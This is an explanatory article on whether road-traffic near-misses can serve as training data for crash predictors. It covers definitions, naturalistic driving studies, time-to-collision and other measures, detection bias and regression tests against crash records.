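# Near-misses as training data for crash prediction

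## What near-misses are and why crash predictors use them

A near-miss in road traffic is an event in which a road user almost hits someone or something. For example, a cyclist might swerve round an opening car door, or a driver might look up from a phone and stop a metre short of the car in front. Road-safety researchers have counted near-misses as a stand-in for crashes since the 1960s. Machine-learning groups now want to train crash predictors on them because crashes on any one road, or in any one fleet of camera-equipped cars, are too rare to provide much training data for a statistical model.

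### The terms

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) defines a crash as any contact with a moving or fixed object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. Even nudging a barrier in a car park counts as a crash under this definition, which covers many more events than appear in police records.

"Near-miss" is the general term for anything that came close to a crash, by any measure, without contact. It covers two narrower terms, near-crash and conflict. In studies of instrumented cars, a near-crash is an event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid contact. Guo and colleagues require the steering, braking or accelerating to approach the limits of what the vehicle can do. A conflict is an encounter in which road users come closer than a chosen threshold on some measure of closeness.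 The best-known measure is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. Near-crashes and conflicts overlap but are not the same. If two cars cross the same patch of a junction half a second apart and neither driver notices, the event may well count as a conflict but not as a near-crash.

A surrogate safety measure is any quantity that researchers compute from non-crash traffic and use instead of crash counts to judge risk. One example is the number of conflicts per hour at a junction.

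Exposure is the amount of driving or traffic in which an event could have occurred, usually measured in vehicle miles. A count of events is of little use for judging risk without it. Suppose drivers are on the phone in a tenth of all crashes. Phone use looks very dangerous if they are on the phone for only a hundredth of all miles, but the figures don't suggest any added risk if they are on the phone for a tenth. Guo (2010) warns in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* that the presence of a factor at a crash does not equal risk.

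### How rare crashes are

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, with 36,640 people killed. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, with 16,750 killed. The rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year, and was 1.05 in the same months of 2025. At the full-year 2025 rate, there is one death about every 91 million miles, a distance that would take a single car driven 10,000 miles a year about 9,000 years to cover.

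Lesser crashes are more common, but police records of them contain little about the seconds beforehand, and that little comes from what drivers and witnesses report afterwards. Researchers capture those seconds through naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary drivers for months with cameras and sensors in their own or lent cars. The first large one was the 100-Car study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran around Washington, DC. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) report in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* that the team recorded each car for about a year, collecting about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving. The 241 drivers included family and friends who borrowed the cars. Five video channels covered the driver's face and hands and the road on every side, and radar behind the number plates measured the distance to other vehicles. The team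 recruited extra drivers under 25 and extra high-mileage drivers to record as many crashes as possible.

The study recorded 82 crashes, of which 69 had complete data and only 15 had come to the attention of the police. It also recorded 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents.

The largest naturalistic study, SHRP 2 (from the second Strategic Highway Research Program), ran at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,100 drivers and 33 million miles for the study. It reports one to two thousand crashes, mostly minor, but elsewhere refers to hundreds; the figure presumably depends on how light a contact counts as a crash. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) divides the data into crashes, near-crashes and baselines, which are samples of ordinary driving used for comparison. Even 33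 million miles of driving would be expected to produce only about a third of one death at the 2025 death rate.

How precisely one can estimate a crash rate depends on the number of crashes recorded. Suppose a record holds *N* moments of driving, each with a small probability *p* of a crash. The expected number of crashes is *Np*, and the actual number typically differs from that by about √(*Np*) through chance alone. Dividing this difference by the expected number gives a relative error of about 1/√(*Np*). A count of *n* crashes therefore has a relative error of about 1/√*n*, which is 10% for 100 crashes and 50% for 4.

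Li and colleagues reach the same expression from the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem that sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. For a rare event, the variance of the estimated *p* cannot fall below about *p*/*N*, so no unbiased estimate from the same crash counts can have a relative error below about 1/√(*Np*). More driving lowers this limit only by increasing *Np*, the expected number of crashes.

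Applied to the 100-Car data, the rule gives this:

| Events in the 100-Car study | Count | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the vehicle ahead | 14 | 27% |
| Police-reported crashes | 15 | 26% |
| All crashes with complete data | 69 | 12% |
| Near-crashes | 761 | 4% |

The 4% is slightly optimistic because the rule assumes that events are independent, and some of the 241 drivers must have had several of the 761 near-crashes. The gain is still large, and it matters most when researchers divide the data. Guo and colleagues give the example of fatigue in run-off-road crashes, a question so specific that even a set of several hundred crashes would include very few relevant cases.

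Crash rates are harder to estimate for a single place. A junction with four crashes last year could have a long-run average of anywhere from about one to about ten a year. At four crashes a year, an engineer would need 25 years of data to reduce the error to 10%. In that time, people would be hurt there, and the junction's signals and traffic would change.

The 4% is the error on the frequency of *near-crashes*, however. To estimate the frequency of crashes, we have to multiply by the crash-to-near-crash ratio, the number of crashes per near-crash under the conditions in question. If the only source for that ratio is the same study (69 divided by 761), the result is the original 69 crashes, with the same 12% error. Near-misses help estimate the absolute number of crashes only if the ratio comes from another source and still holds, or if some other argument links near-crashes to crashes.

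### Three meanings of "crash prediction"

Whether that catch bites depends on what one is trying to predict, and the phrase "crash prediction" covers at least three tasks.

A highway agency wants to know how many crashes a road will have so that it can decide where to spend its money. It usually uses regression models that relate yearly crash counts to factors such as traffic volume and road layout. Because the agency needs an absolute number of crashes, predicting it from near-crashes requires knowing the ratio of crashes to near-crashes and how that ratio varies from site to site.

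Researchers studying drowsiness or phone use want to know which drivers or behaviours raise crash risk, and by what factor. Near-crashes can give the right relative risk if the ratio of crashes to near-crashes is the same in the groups being compared. For example, if there is one crash for every ten near-crashes among both drowsy and alert drivers, the ratio cancels, so researchers don't need to know it. Guo and colleagues use a constant ratio as their criterion, because adding near-crashes to crashes then does not change the estimated odds ratio. If the ratio differs between the two groups, the estimate shifts.

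A collision-warning system has to judge whether a particular car will crash in the next few seconds, early enough to brake. It therefore has to distinguish crashes from near-misses that look much the same beforehand, a difference that the other two tasks can sometimes average out. Li and colleagues point out that many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely. They consider surrogate measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

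Near-misses could serve one of these tasks and fail another. For example, a busy slip road where alert drivers merge into small gaps at similar speeds might produce conflicts all day but few crashes. A rural bend where cars leave the road at night with nobody else around might produce several crashes and almost no conflicts, since a conflict takes two road users. (Guo and colleagues note that conflict studies commonly leave out single-vehicle events.) An agency that ranked the two sites by conflicts would fix the wrong one. But the slip-road conflicts might still show quite accurately that drivers on the phone merge later and closer than others do.

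Ambitious proposals can easily blur the distinction between predicting a road's crash rate and predicting risk from second to second. Li and colleagues want a single programme to link the two, and would enlarge crash datasets with non-crash scenes that a model itself rates as dangerous. Evidence that near-misses help predict one is not yet evidence that they help predict the other.

### From Heinrich's triangle to the phone

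The idea of learning from accidents that almost happened came from factories. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a book on industrial accidents containing what people now call Heinrich's triangle. The version that Guo and colleagues reproduce has 300 unsafe acts at the base, 29 minor injuries above them, and one major injury at the top. Heinrich's followers concluded that mild events greatly outnumber severe ones, and they aimed to reduce the mild events, expecting the severe ones to fall too.

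The policy follows from the triangle's proportion only if unsafe acts, minor injuries and major injuries share the same underlying causal mechanism, an assumption Guo and colleagues spell out. If the 300 and the one had different causes, a factory could eliminate most of the 300 and still have its major injury.

Two General Motors researchers, Perkins and Harris, brought the idea to road traffic in 1968 when they published the traffic conflict technique, which they had developed to evaluate vehicle safety. Observers stood at a junction and counted the times one road user's action forced another to brake or swerve. In a few days they could gather numbers that would have taken years to get from crash records, and highway engineers adopted the technique for assessing junctions. But the observers had to judge by eye how serious each conflict was, and they did not always agree. A few days was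 also too short to see crashes at the same place, so nobody could check the conflicts against crashes from the same period.

Christer Hydén, working at Lund in Sweden, produced the best-known illustration of the idea in 1987. His pyramid covers all encounters between road users. Undisturbed passages form the base, with potential, slight and serious conflicts above them in progressively thinner layers. Crashes form the tip, with fatal ones at the very top. Unlike Heinrich's separate categories, Hydén's layers form a continuum, which encourages readers to see a crash as a conflict that went slightly further.

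Instrumented cars then removed some of the observers' difficulties. Cameras and radar record crashes and near-crashes over the same months and miles, and an analyst can replay the video. Phones and factory-fitted sensors have since made it possible to collect data from far more drivers, but in less detail. They typically log hard-braking events, which are decelerations beyond a set threshold, without recording what the driver was braking for.

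The ratio of near-misses to crashes varies widely between studies. The 100-Car study recorded about 11 near-crashes for each crash, while Guo and colleagues cite work on simulated traffic that found roughly 20,000 conflicts per crash. Much of that gap presumably comes from differences in how each project defined near-misses and crashes. A ratio from one source therefore can't be applied to near-misses from another unless the definitions match.

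The triangle, the pyramid and the phone data all rest on the assumption that minor and serious events differ in degree and not in kind. Guo and colleagues break this assumption into two conditions for using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. The two should have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly associated across different settings. One condition can hold without the other. For example, hot weather might raise both ice-cream sales and drownings, but studying ice-cream sales wouldn't explain how people drown.

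The definitions themselves give some reason for doubt. A near-crash requires that somebody reacted. When a driver falls asleep and drifts into a tree at full speed, nobody reacts, and it is not clear which near-crash would be the milder version of that crash. Guo, who generally favours using near-crashes, says that the two are "different by definition" and that the value of near-crashes depends on the purpose of the study. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which sorted 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity, supports their use for modelling events of moderate and high severity, and leaves the most extreme crashes to future research.

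## Choosing a measure of closeness and collecting the events

Roadside cameras are suited to finding conflicts, and instrumented cars mostly to finding near-crashes, so two teams recording the same traffic could collect rather different events.

### Four measures of closeness

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. A car 20 m behind another and travelling 5 m/s faster has a TTC of 4 s. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) give the usual formula for one vehicle following another, which makes the TTC infinite whenever the follower is no faster than the leader. So if a car is 5 m behind a lorry and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the TTC is infinite, although the car's driver could do very little if the lorry braked hard.

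In a near-miss somebody usually brakes or swerves, so the time to collision (TTC) changes throughout the encounter. Many analysts keep the lowest value. Hydén's Swedish technique uses the value when someone starts to take evasive action, as McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. The two methods can give different values for the same event.

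Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. An analyst can read both moments off a video without assuming anything about speed or course. But PET only works when the road users' paths cross. De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, consider it mostly useful at places such as junctions, where the area of a possible collision is known. PET can also make a narrow escape look harmless. If a driver brakes hard to a stop, waits, and then moves off, many seconds pass between the first departure and the second arrival.

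Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. A car that brakes at *a* loses a closing speed *v* over a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Setting that distance equal to the gap *d* gives a required deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, or *v* divided by twice the TTC. The calculation assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that braking starts at once.

A severity measure describes how bad the crash would have been. The best known is Delta-V, the change in speed that a road user would undergo on impact. If the two road users stick together, conservation of momentum makes each one's Delta-V equal to the closing speed multiplied by the other's share of their combined mass. Delta-V is therefore half the closing speed for each of two cars of equal mass, and 95% of it for a 75 kg pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car.

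Two encounters with the same TTC show why the choice of measure matters:

| | Slow encounter | Fast encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 2 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap | 2 m | 20 m |
| TTC | 1 s | 1 s |
| Required deceleration | 1 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Required deceleration if the driver reacts half a second later | 2 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| Delta-V for equal cars, no braking | 1 m/s | 10 m/s |

The slow driver needs to brake only lightly. The fast driver needs to decelerate at more than 8 m/s², the level counted as emergency braking in one method in McClafferty and Walker's review, so braking alone will not prevent the crash. De Gelder and colleagues stress that required deceleration measures risk only when compared with the deceleration the vehicle can achieve. On a wet road, a vehicle might not be able to achieve even 5 m/s².

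Delta-V has the opposite weakness to TTC, since it ignores how close the crash was. Two cars passing safely in opposite lanes have a very large potential Delta-V. McClafferty and Walker describe an extended version that accounts for the speed road users could still have lost by braking in the time left. In the fast encounter above, braking at 8 m/s² over the 20 m gap would reduce the closing speed to about 9 m/s, giving each car a Delta-V of about 4.5 m/s. In the slow encounter, the car would stop with most of the gap left.

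None of these measures, in its usual form, applies to a single-vehicle event such as a car drifting towards a ditch. ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), a standard vocabulary for such data, has a separate term for single-vehicle conflicts. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) handles them with the same calculation as conflicts between vehicles by treating the road edge as an object. The method projects the vehicle's movement forward and finds the earliest time at which the vehicle's outline would overlap any object, such as another car, an obstacle or the road edge.

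It is difficult to decide what to assume about steering. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car 1 m from the outer edge will leave the road after about 14 m if it goes straight. At 15 m/s that takes less than a second, so an analyst who assumes a straight course would record a near-miss on practically every bend. The framework allows other assumptions, such as a constant steering angle, but the analyst still needs to know where the road edge is.

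### Where to set the threshold

To count conflicts, researchers must choose a threshold for the measure, and they have not agreed on one. *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool* (Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif, 2023) reviews studies that call a conflict critical when the time-to-collision (TTC) is below 1.5 s and others that use 3 s. Thresholds for post-encroachment time (PET) range from 1 s to 6.5 s.

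A higher threshold gives more events and so less random error, but more of them are ordinary driving. Nothing in the data marks the point where one turns into the other. The right point also depends on speed. The table gives the required deceleration, in m/s², of an encounter exactly at the threshold:

| Closing speed | TTC of 1 s | TTC of 1.5 s | TTC of 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
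| 10 m/s | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 m/s | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

No single time-to-collision threshold works well at both low and high closing speeds. A threshold of 2.5 s includes cars rolling gently to the back of a queue, while a threshold of 1 s counts a car closing at 20 m/s only when it is already too late to stop.

Researchers have tested thresholds against crash records but still disagree on which to use, partly because the tests concern different manoeuvres. Kondyli and colleagues describe a study of 18 junctions in Atlanta that tried ten post-encroachment time (PET) thresholds, from 1 to 10 s, on left-turning cars meeting oncoming traffic. Conflicts with a PET under 1 s correlated best with crashes. Another team, studying right-angle crashes in Indiana, found a significant correlation with a threshold of 6.5 s.

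Practitioners also use different thresholds. At one session of a Western ITE (Institute of Transportation Engineers) meeting, the talk *Innovative Mobility* defined a high-risk near-miss as a PET of at most 2 s with a minimum speed of 30 mph between vehicles, or 20 mph if a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Another talk, *Near Miss Data at Scale*, described software that flags every PET under 3 s for a person to review. The speed minimum deals with the problem in the top row of the table, while the software leaves that problem to the reviewer.

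Braking thresholds raise the same issue. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) compares two braking thresholds on recorded highway traffic and concludes that changing the threshold changes the kind of behaviour captured as well as the sample size. The harder braking events began at a mean TTC of 8.42 s and the milder ones at 12.68 s. Both means are far above any usual conflict threshold, so permissive braking thresholds mostly capture normal driving.

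### Two-dimensional and probabilistic measures

The standard TTC formula treats vehicles as points on a line, so it cannot predict a sideswipe. A two-dimensional TTC calculates one time for closing the gap lengthways and another for closing it sideways. Each time counts only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and the smaller of the two is the TTC. An earlier version assumed that both vehicles point the same way, but Behera and colleagues allow for different headings and for the separate angles of a lorry's tractor and trailer.

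They tested this on 30 simulated scenarios in which a lorry cut in front of a car. Their measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, while the earlier version identified 7, and did about as well as existing measures on rear-end collisions. This is a small, simulated sample, but a dataset built with the earlier formula could evidently miss a large share of sideswipes.

The extra dimensions also affect the choice of threshold. Li, Anis and colleagues compared one-dimensional with three-dimensional TTC in simulation and found differences of about 20% when the TTC was under 1.5 s and as much as 300% when it was over. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 s therefore adds the events that one-dimensional TTC measures least accurately.

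Probabilistic measures replace the single assumed future with a range of possible ones. De Gelder and colleagues describe an early example that uses the TTC to estimate the probability that a driver would fail to brake in time, given how reaction times and braking ability vary. Suppose the TTC is 1.5 s and the car can brake at 8 m/s². If the car is closing at 10 m/s, it needs 6.25 m of the 15 m gap to brake, which leaves the driver 0.88 s to react. The crash probability is the share of drivers who take longer than that. At 20 m/s the driver has only 0.25 s, which is too short for practically anyone, while at 2 m/s the driver has nearly 1.4 s.

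De Gelder and colleagues generalise the approach. They learn from recorded traffic how situations like the present one tend to develop, simulate many possible continuations, and average the crash probability over them. In symbols, the probability of a crash *C* in situation *x* is

*P*(*C* | *x*) = ∫ *P*(*C* | *x*, *y*) *p*(*y* | *x*) d*y*,

where *y* is a possible future, *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely that future is, and *P*(*C* | *x*, *y*) is the chance of a crash if it comes about. A regression model fitted to the simulations then makes the estimate fast enough to use while driving.

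The result can be compared between a merge and a queue, and the analyst can use a model of a particular driver or automated system. But the driver model and the recorded traffic limit its accuracy. De Gelder and colleagues say risk has no known ground truth, so they check only that their measure rises and falls as expected. The measure may rank encounters sensibly, but an output of 0.02 does not necessarily mean that 2 in 100 such encounters end in a crash.

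### From a jolt in the data to a labelled event

Few instrumented-car studies compute any of these measures for every second of driving. SHRP 2 holds 5.5 million usable trip recordings, too many for anyone to watch. Hankey and colleagues describe how the team narrowed them down with about a dozen triggers, programs that search the sensor data for signs of a crash or an evasive manoeuvre. Drivers could also press a button to report an incident, and a few events came from study-site reports or from analysts who happened to notice them.

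These were some of the triggers and the share of flagged moments that reviewers confirmed as a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict:

| Trigger | Threshold | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.65 g (6.4 m/s²) | 22% |
| Braking on a freeway | 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | Any activation | 4% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.75 g for 0.2 s | 2% |
| Incident button | Driver presses it | 15% |

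A reviewer watches four to five clips to confirm one event when the trigger is set at 0.65 g, about twelve at the milder freeway threshold, and about fifty for sideways acceleration. This workload limits how low a team can set a trigger. The SHRP 2 team reviewed the flagged moments with the most violent sensor readings first. Reviewers ultimately looked at parts of about 6.7% of the trips.

A reviewer then decides from the video what happened. Under the Virginia Tech definition a near-crash has to meet four criteria:

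1. It is not a crash. The vehicle touches nothing and does not leave the road.
2. Nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused it. A deliberately aggressive lane change does not count unless it leads to something unexpected, such as a conflict with a car the driver hadn't seen.
3. At least one road user had to steer, brake or accelerate to avoid a crash.
4. The evasion had to be rapid. McClafferty and Walker say that the time available is often 2 s or less, but that this isn't an absolute limit.

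The SHRP 2 team classed events that needed evasion, but not rapid evasion, as "crash-relevant conflicts" and did not annotate them further. For crashes and near-crashes, analysts coded 75 variables, such as what the driver was doing and what set the event off, and a second person checked each one. In periodic tests, the analysts matched an expert answer 88% of the time on average. They scored only 70% to 80% on the participant's evasive manoeuvre, so a model trained on that label will learn some of its errors.

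By 2016 this process had found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Hankey and colleagues warned that many more near-crashes than crashes remained undetected, because the project had concentrated on finding crashes. Eight years later, McClafferty and Walker reported over 1,500 crashes and nearly 7,000 near-crashes from the same study. The number of near-crashes per crash had risen from under two to about four and a half with no additional driving. Anyone who uses this ratio needs to know how thoroughly the team searched.

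### Rating how severe a near-crash was

A near-crash leaves no damage to measure, and its severity is a matter of judgement. McClafferty and Walker tried to make the judgement repeatable with a four-level scale based on approach speed and the lowest TTC:

| Level | Minimum approach speed | And at least one of |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30 mph | 50 mph or more; TTC of 0.5 s or less; meets "high" and one party is especially vulnerable |
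| High | 15 mph | 35 mph or more; TTC of 1 s or less; meets "moderate" and one party is especially vulnerable |
| Moderate | None | 15 mph or more; TTC of 1.5 s or less; meets "lower" and one party is especially vulnerable |
| Lower | None | Any other near-crash |

The minimum speeds keep slow events from rating too high. In one real rear-end event, the cars came within half a metre of each other, with a TTC of 0.17 s. The approach speed was only about 10 mph, so the event counts as moderate.

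Three experienced analysts tested the scale by rating the same events independently. In round 0 they relied on instinct, with only the names of the levels and a short phrase for each. Round 1 introduced the written rules, and round 2 added a one-page chart and 17 worked examples. Round 3 repeated the procedure on more events. The bottom row shows the agreement expected if three people chose among the four levels at random, and is not from McClafferty and Walker.

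| Round | Events | All three agree | At least two agree | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 22% | 75% | 66% |
| 1 | 32 | 9% | 66% | 53% |
| 2 | 32 | 25% | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 32% | 85% | 77% |
| Random choice | | 6% | 62.5% | 34% |

The table supports a weaker claim than McClafferty and Walker's conclusion that raters can apply the scale reliably. At least two of the three raters agreed on 85% of events, but random choice would produce 62.5%. All three agreed on only a third of the events in the last round. Agreement within one level, at 77%, is a clearer improvement on chance, although it falls short of the "80%+" in the report's own discussion. Agreement was at first lower with the rules than when the raters used instinct. The raters attributed this to unfamiliarity, and one of the three was also new in round 1.

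Some of the disagreement may come from the worked examples. One of them is a rear-end event with an approach speed of about 32 mph and a TTC of 0.86 s. It is labeled "critical", but under the written rules it is only "high" unless one party was vulnerable in a way the notes don't mention.

Agreement also depended on the type of event. In round 3, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 0.7 levels for rear-end conflicts, 1.3 for road departures and 1.5 for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Random ratings would differ by 1.9. The 100 events were spread over eight types, so each figure must come from only about a dozen events. Even so, a model that weights its training data by severity would have unreliable weights for conflicts with pedestrians. Every event in the test had already been classified as a near-crash, so the figures don't measure how well raters agree on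 what counts as one.

### How accurate roadside video is

Roadside systems don't use a trigger; their software follows every road user through a junction and calculates PET and TTC for each pair. Kondyli and colleagues tested one such product, from Transoft Solutions, at two signalised junctions in Overland Park, Kansas. They took 60 hours of video from each junction, randomly sampled a tenth of the conflicts that the software reported at under 5 s, and timed them by hand, frame by frame.

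The software's values were generally too long. For the conflicts it placed under 2 s, pooled over both junctions, the PET results were:

| Conditions | Conflicts checked | Mean PET, software | Mean PET, by hand | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, peak hours | 16 | 1.73 s | 1.36 s | 28% |
| Sun, peak hours | 51 | 1.78 s | 1.45 s | 24% |
| Sun, off-peak | 33 | 1.75 s | 1.50 s | 17% |

An error of about 0.3 s matters when the threshold is 2 s, because the software records a conflict with a true PET of 1.8 s as about 2.1 s and leaves it out of the critical group. Conflicts that the software placed between 2 and 3 s averaged about 2.5 s by its own timing but under 2.2 s when timed by hand, so many of them were presumably critical. A city that uses this tool to count conflicts under 2 s will count too few.

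Kondyli and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of locating a vehicle's front and rear bumpers in a camera image, and describe it as consistent across sites. But in sunny peak hours the average error for critical conflicts was 0.36 s at one junction and 0.26 s at the other, which suggests checking manually at each new site before applying a correction. Flagging everything under 3 s and reviewing the clips, as in the *Near Miss Data at Scale* talk, would also recover most of the misplaced conflicts.

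The TTC errors were similar for critical conflicts in sunny peak hours, at 19%, but the manual values are less certain because a TTC refers to a collision that never happened. For values over 2 s, the team had to assume where the collision would have been. The comparison also started with conflicts that the software had reported, so it doesn't measure how many close encounters the software missed.

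### What triggers leave out

A trigger on braking or swerving detects only the driver's response to danger. McClafferty and Walker call the size of an evasive manoeuvre a poor predictor of how urgent the situation was, because drivers often over- or underreact. An event in which a nervous driver brakes hard for a distant car gets reviewed, while one in which a driver looking at a phone narrowly misses a cyclist without noticing almost certainly does not.

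The way near-misses are collected can make a dataset appear to confirm something that the method built into it. In *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020), the researchers identified near-crashes by unusual vehicle movements during a 30-day road test and found 3,374, along with one crash. Nearly all the near-crashes involved hard braking, which the researchers took to mean that drivers tend to avoid crashes by braking. That may be true, but a search for unusual movements would miss drivers who did nothing and were lucky, so the result would have been much the same even if there were many of them.

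Commercial systems can select in the same way. The fleet-management company Verizon Connect describes a dashcam service in which an AI system checks a clip for a near-miss only after an event such as hard braking has triggered a review.

A crash, by contrast, jolts the sensors whether or not the driver reacted. The SHRP 2 figures are consistent with this. In Hankey and colleagues' counts, the two braking triggers and the anti-lock brakes account for about 96% of confirmed near-crash detections but only 52% of crash detections. The steering and sideways-acceleration triggers account for 3% of near-crash detections and 31% of crash detections. These are shares of detections, not events, because one event can set off several triggers.

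For a crash predictor the consequence can be severe. Take 1,000 close encounters, with invented numbers, and suppose that every reaction and every impact sets off a trigger:

| | Crashes | Misses | Misses in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reacted | 5 | 895 | 895 |
| Driver did not react | 10 | 90 | 0 |

Drivers who fail to react crash 10% of the time, but in the dataset they crash every time, because the 90 events in which they avoided a crash by luck are missing. A model trained on it would predict a crash whenever a driver failed to react. If distracted drivers often fail to react, the near-crashes will also include too few of them, and a study using the dataset will underestimate the danger of phone use.

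The car's own sensors can also miss an event when only the other party reacts. Hankey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that almost hits the side of the participant's car. If the participant neither brakes nor swerves, possibly only the incident button would have flagged the event. They also think severe near-crashes are much more likely than severe crashes to go undetected, because the strength of the sensor readings is a poorer guide to the severity of a near-crash.

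The mix of drivers in a dataset also matters. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that SHRP 2 over-represents young and old drivers, in addition to the sampling bias in its near-crashes. The paper found that it could ignore the age bias when modeling how the car in front behaves, but the same cannot be assumed for a model of how drivers react.

Researchers can partly address these gaps before any statistical correction. A SHRP 2 table records how each event was or could have been found, so users can separate events whose detection depended on hard braking from the rest. Hankey and colleagues also recommend running new triggers on the forward radar data. A radar trigger could flag a short TTC whether or not anyone braked, which would add some events in which the driver never reacted, though only when the danger was in front of them.

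## Checking whether near-misses track crashes from road to road

Suppose the junctions in a city differ only in how busy they are, so that a junction with ten times the traffic has ten times the conflicts and ten times the crashes. Conflicts and crashes would then correlate perfectly across the city, but counting conflicts would add nothing to counting cars, which would rank the junctions in the same order.

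At real junctions, counts of the most common kind of conflict can reflect little more than the amount of traffic. In 1982, observers counted conflicts for four days at each of 46 junctions around Kansas City, in a study for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US highways agency. FHWA's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (Migletz, Glauz and Bauer, 1985) reports that conflicts between vehicles travelling in the same direction, by far the most common kind, averaged between 45 and 50 per thousand vehicles at busy and quiet junctions alike, with or without signals.

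Exposure also changes with the time of day. Dozza (2020), in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes*, compared 475 single-bicycle crashes in central Gothenburg with the number of cyclists passing 11 counting stations. Most crashes happened at commuting times, when the risk per cyclist was below average. The risk was highest after midnight and at weekends.

### The regression test

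To separate near-misses from traffic, researchers usually fit a regression that predicts each site's crash count from its traffic, its layout and its near-miss rate together. A common form is

*μ* = *E* × exp(*β*₀ + *β*₁ log *r* + *β*₂*x*₂ + …),

where *μ* is the expected number of crashes, *E* is the exposure in vehicle miles, *r* is the number of near-misses per mile, and the *x* terms describe the road. Multiplying by *E* removes the advantage that junction A had through traffic alone.

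Doubling the near-miss rate multiplies the expected crashes by 2 to the power *β*₁. If *β*₁ is 0, near-misses add no predictive information beyond the model's other variables. If it is 1, expected crashes rise in proportion to near-misses, so all roads of a given kind have the same ratio of expected crashes to near-misses.

Actual crash counts vary around *μ*. If the model captured every difference between sites, the variance of the counts would equal *μ*, as in a Poisson distribution. Sites always differ in ways the model leaves out, so most researchers use a negative binomial model, which has a variance of *μ* + *μ*²/*φ*. A small *φ* means large unexplained differences. A Poisson model fitted to the same data would understate the uncertainty in *β*₁.

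The scatter also limits how well any measure can correlate with crash counts, so a modest correlation doesn't prove that a measure is poor. Suppose sites average one crash a year and their true long-run rates have a variance of 0.25. Chance adds 1 to that, so the yearly counts have a variance of 1.25. Even the true rates would then have a correlation of only √(0.25/1.25), or about 0.45, with the counts.

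### Hard braking and ten years of crashes

The largest test so far comes from Google and co-authors including Feng Guo of Virginia Tech. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using navigation through Android Auto, Google's system for connecting a phone to a car's display. The team divided the number of braking events on each segment by the miles those same cars had driven there.

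Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, give the threshold for hard braking as 3 m/s² and interpret such braking as an evasive manoeuvre. That interpretation is generous, because SHRP 2's freeway trigger had almost the same threshold and reviewers confirmed only 8% of the events it flagged.

The averages by road type are below. The last column, the braking rate divided by the crash rate, is rough because the published braking rates have only one significant figure.

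| Road type | State | Braking events per 1,000 miles | Crashes per million miles | Braking events per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | California | 30 | 7.5 | 4,000 |
| | Virginia | 20 | 6.8 | 2,900 |
| Arterial roads | California | 30 | 7.0 | 4,300 |
| | Virginia | 30 | 8.1 | 3,700 |
| Highways with level junctions | California | 20 | 6.2 | 3,200 |
| | Virginia | 2 | 6.4 | 300 |
| Controlled-access highways | California | 3 | 5.1 | 600 |
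| | Virginia | 3 | 2.1 | 1,400 |

The Virginia figure of 2 may be a misprint for 20, which would put that row in line with its neighbours.

The negative binomial model controlled for traffic, road type, number of lanes, ramps, lane changes and bends. The coefficient on the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007). The heading of the results table gives the predictor as the logarithm of the braking rate. If that is right and the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. If the predictor is instead the plain rate, going from no hard braking to 30 events per 1,000 miles would raise expected crashes by less than 1% even in Virginia.

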